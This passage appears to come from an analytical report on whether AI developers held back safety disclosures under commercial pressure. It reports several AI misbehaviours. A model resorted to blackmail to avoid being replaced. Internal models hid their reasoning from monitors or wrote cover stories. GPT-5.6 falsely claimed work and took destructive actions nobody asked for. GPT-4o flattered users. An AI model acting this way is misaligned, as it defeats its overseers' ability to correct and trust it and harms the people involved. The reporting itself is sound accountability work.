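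xAI published the results six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It also published a risk framework, which guarded against a model with dangerous aims of its own by requiring the model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour. A company can therefore publish on time and in full but still tell readers very little if it has measured the wrong thing.

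These companies had quite different owners. Google belongs to an ordinary listed company, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors owed investors nothing, and xAI was an unlisted company that Musk controlled. A duty to shareholders can't easily explain why all three published late, but their competition for the same customers might.

The record for 2026 is mixed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. In July the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, says the model came with no system card or safety results, and accuses the company of "betting that price wins over transparency". The accusation is a guess about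 motive, and the claim about the missing card also needs confirming because the article appeared on a site that seems to rely on AI writers.

Park contrasts this with OpenAI, which made GPT-5.6 generally available the same week and disclosed in its system card that the model had claimed to have done work it hadn't and had taken destructive actions nobody asked for. Park also says Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2. In 2025, Google could break its 2023 promise without breaking any law. A missing report is more serious now because SB 53 requires the larger developers to publish at least a summary.

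### Less time to test

A developer can also avoid finding problems by testing its models less thoroughly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months previously. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some people testing o3, the reasoning model it released in April 2025, had less than a week.

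The paper's sources, who included people involved in the testing, blamed competition. One said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. Another said testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

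Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of how thorough the testing was. But automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for, and the GPT-4 example suggests that some dangers take time to notice. OpenAI can honestly publish every result it has and still know less about its model than it would have after another month of testing.

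The Washington Post had published a similar report in July 2024, describing how OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025 and stopped treating persuasion as a danger to test for before release. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described this change as dropping mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's.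 Anthropic's old policy contained much the same exception, including a promise to be open about using it.

Anthropic's staff were also under time pressure when they used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own tests, as the company acknowledged in the model's system card in February 2026. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could exploit this practice to distort the results. Readers know about the problem only because Anthropic disclosed it, so the case is evidence of both hurried testing and candour.

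By November 2026 commercial pressure seemed to have eased a little. A spokesperson in Anthropic's press office said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more work on security, and OpenAI's press office said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Research that stayed inside

The clearest accusation that a company suppressed safety research for commercial reasons concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said it had refused to publish work showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a study of weaknesses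 in ChatGPT because it worried that publication would look like hostile retaliation against OpenAI.

DeepMind disputed the second charge, saying that it regularly published security research after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw. DeepMind has good reason to withhold some papers, because publishing a method for training better models helps competitors and possibly criminals. But that reason doesn't apply to a finding that its own product is less safe than another company's. The accounts are anonymous and nobody has published the blocked papers, so outsiders can't judge how serious the findings were.

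OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings that AI might harm jobs, and preferred to publish favourable ones. At least two members of the research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the field's leading company it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. A spokesperson said that the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

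Kwon's memo is more direct evidence of what executives thought than most sources are. In it, Kwon treats OpenAI's commercial role as a reason to handle research differently from a university, but doesn't tell anyone to suppress a result. The memo was about unemployment, not catastrophe, so it doesn't prove that a company would hesitate to publish bad news about viruses, though one that hesitates over bad news about jobs might well do so.

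Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, worked much closer to catastrophic risk. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the company's high profile had made it hard for him to publish on all the topics he thought important. He thought some limits were reasonable for any company, but had come to see OpenAI's as too strict. He didn't say what he would have published or attribute the limits to money.

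A year earlier, Altman had objected to an academic paper co-written by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and OpenAI director. The paper compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to the New York Times, Altman complained that it was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Fear of a regulator explains his complaint better than any duty to shareholders. Toner defended the paper as ordinary academic analysis. She had already published it, so his complaint kept nothing from the public, and she was one of the directors who soon voted to dismiss him.

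### The transparency index

Evidence from individual cases depends on what happened to leak, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company it covers on the same 100 questions, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

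Changes in the test could explain much of that fall. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised versions of old ones and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made several questions harder. For instance, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. The group of companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI included for the first time.

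The earlier rise is just as hard to interpret. The researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies made new information public on an average of nearly 17 questions each. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from 14. The researchers themselves gathered the information for another six, including Anthropic and xAI, with some help from an AI agent.

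Comparing companies within one edition is safer, because they all faced the same questions. Among the six companies assessed in every edition, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second-to-last. Between the last two editions, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost five and Amazon two. A harder test alone would not explain why some companies' scores fell so much more than others', though the new questions may have suited some companies better.

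A few disclosures also stopped altogether. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but stopped doing so in 2025. Its total score still rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

The index gives little information about catastrophic risk. Only ten questions deal directly with a model's risks and the measures taken against them, so a company could miss all ten and still score 90. Most of the others are about data, computing power, customers and company policies. Wan and colleagues find that companies usually publish some results from risk tests, but often explain their methods too vaguely for outsiders to repeat the tests.

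Commercial incentives can favour disclosure. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Business customers may insist on knowing what they are buying, so disclosure may help sales. IBM is also a listed company whose directors owe the usual duties to shareholders, and it scored far above Anthropic, a public benefit corporation. However, IBM doesn't build the most powerful models, so it probably has fewer alarming findings to publish.

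Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. They also think the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. Ten companies they contacted didn't take part. Of those that gave a reason, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another that such transparency didn't suit a company serving businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

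### Doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

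Developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but her sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading "cover story". Some employees thought the problems had a technical solution, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

Employees who knew the possible consequences of releasing these models feared that executives would "choose profits over safety", and several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. In these responses, neither company disputed what the employees said about the models.

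This is a fear about what executives may do, not an account of what they have done. The leaders had also given part of the warning themselves. Hubinger wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Anthropic had acknowledged in its prospectus that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives. The public had heard the general warning, but the claim that particular models already running inside the companies might be beyond control reached it only through anonymous employees.

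The companies have been quicker to publicise what their models can achieve. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Keeping the strongest models inside the companies, which some employees favour, could weaken disclosure further. A system card normally accompanies a release, so an unreleased model may never get one. The company could still profit from the model, for example by selling products built with its help. Outsiders would then depend mainly on confidential reports to the authorities, whatever the company chose to publish under its policies, and leaks.

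### When companies published the bad news

In April 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking and the danger this posed. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

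If Anthropic had wanted to play down the danger, it could have released the model quietly or said that the model needed more polishing. Epoch AI found in a review that the danger was real, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic got publicity but went without months of general sales, and shareholders who wanted only quick revenue would hardly have chosen that.

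A year earlier, Anthropic had also published an unflattering result about a model it was selling. The system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs of one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later found that top models from OpenAI, Google and others also frequently resorted to blackmail in tests that left them few options, as Nolan recounts. It is easier for a company to publish such results about competitors, but Anthropic had already published the result about its own model.

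OpenAI admitted to something closer to a commercial motive. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in a way that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then volunteered that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off before launch, but that it had gone ahead because users in a small trial liked the new version. It called this the wrong decision. The harm was far from catastrophic, which probably made the admission easier.

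These cases show that commercial pressure doesn't always stop companies from disclosing bad results. But a company that has disclosed many bad results may still have withheld a worse one, because it chooses what to publish.

### Grading the evidence

In the table, direct evidence of a commercial motive means a statement by an insider or in an internal document that money or competition was the reason. An outside expert's inference doesn't count, however plausible.

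No company in these cases cited its duty to shareholders as the reason for saying less, and none of the critics quoted here claimed to have seen such a reason in private. That is not conclusive, because legal advice to a board is confidential and a company has little to gain from disclosing it. The argument against shareholder duty as the cause is stronger for most of OpenAI's cases. The exit agreements, the missing GPT-4.1 report, the shortened tests and the departures over economic research all date from before October 2025, and until then OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to investors.

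| Item | Did the company hold information back? | Is there direct evidence of a commercial motive? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, to May 2024 | Probably, by silencing former staff | No; the threat was financial, but the purpose is unknown |
| Complaint to the securities regulator, July 2024 | Alleged | No |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Yes, according to the signers | Some; insiders blamed financial incentives but gave no example |
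| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Yes, for weeks to months | No; outside experts blamed competition |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Yes, it had no report of its own | No |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Yes, for six weeks | No |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | Reportedly | No |
| OpenAI's shortened testing, 2024 and 2025 | Not shown; the company learned less | Yes, from anonymous insiders |
| Google DeepMind's unpublished papers, 2025 | Yes, according to researchers | Yes, from anonymous insiders; partly denied |
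| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Yes, according to insiders; not about catastrophe | Some; a memo cited the company's role in the market |
| Transparency index, 2025 | Yes, on many subjects, few of them about catastrophe | No |
| Staff doubts about unreleased models, November 2026 | Partly; leaders gave general warnings | No; employees feared what executives would do |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No; Anthropic announced the danger | No; the delay cost it sales |
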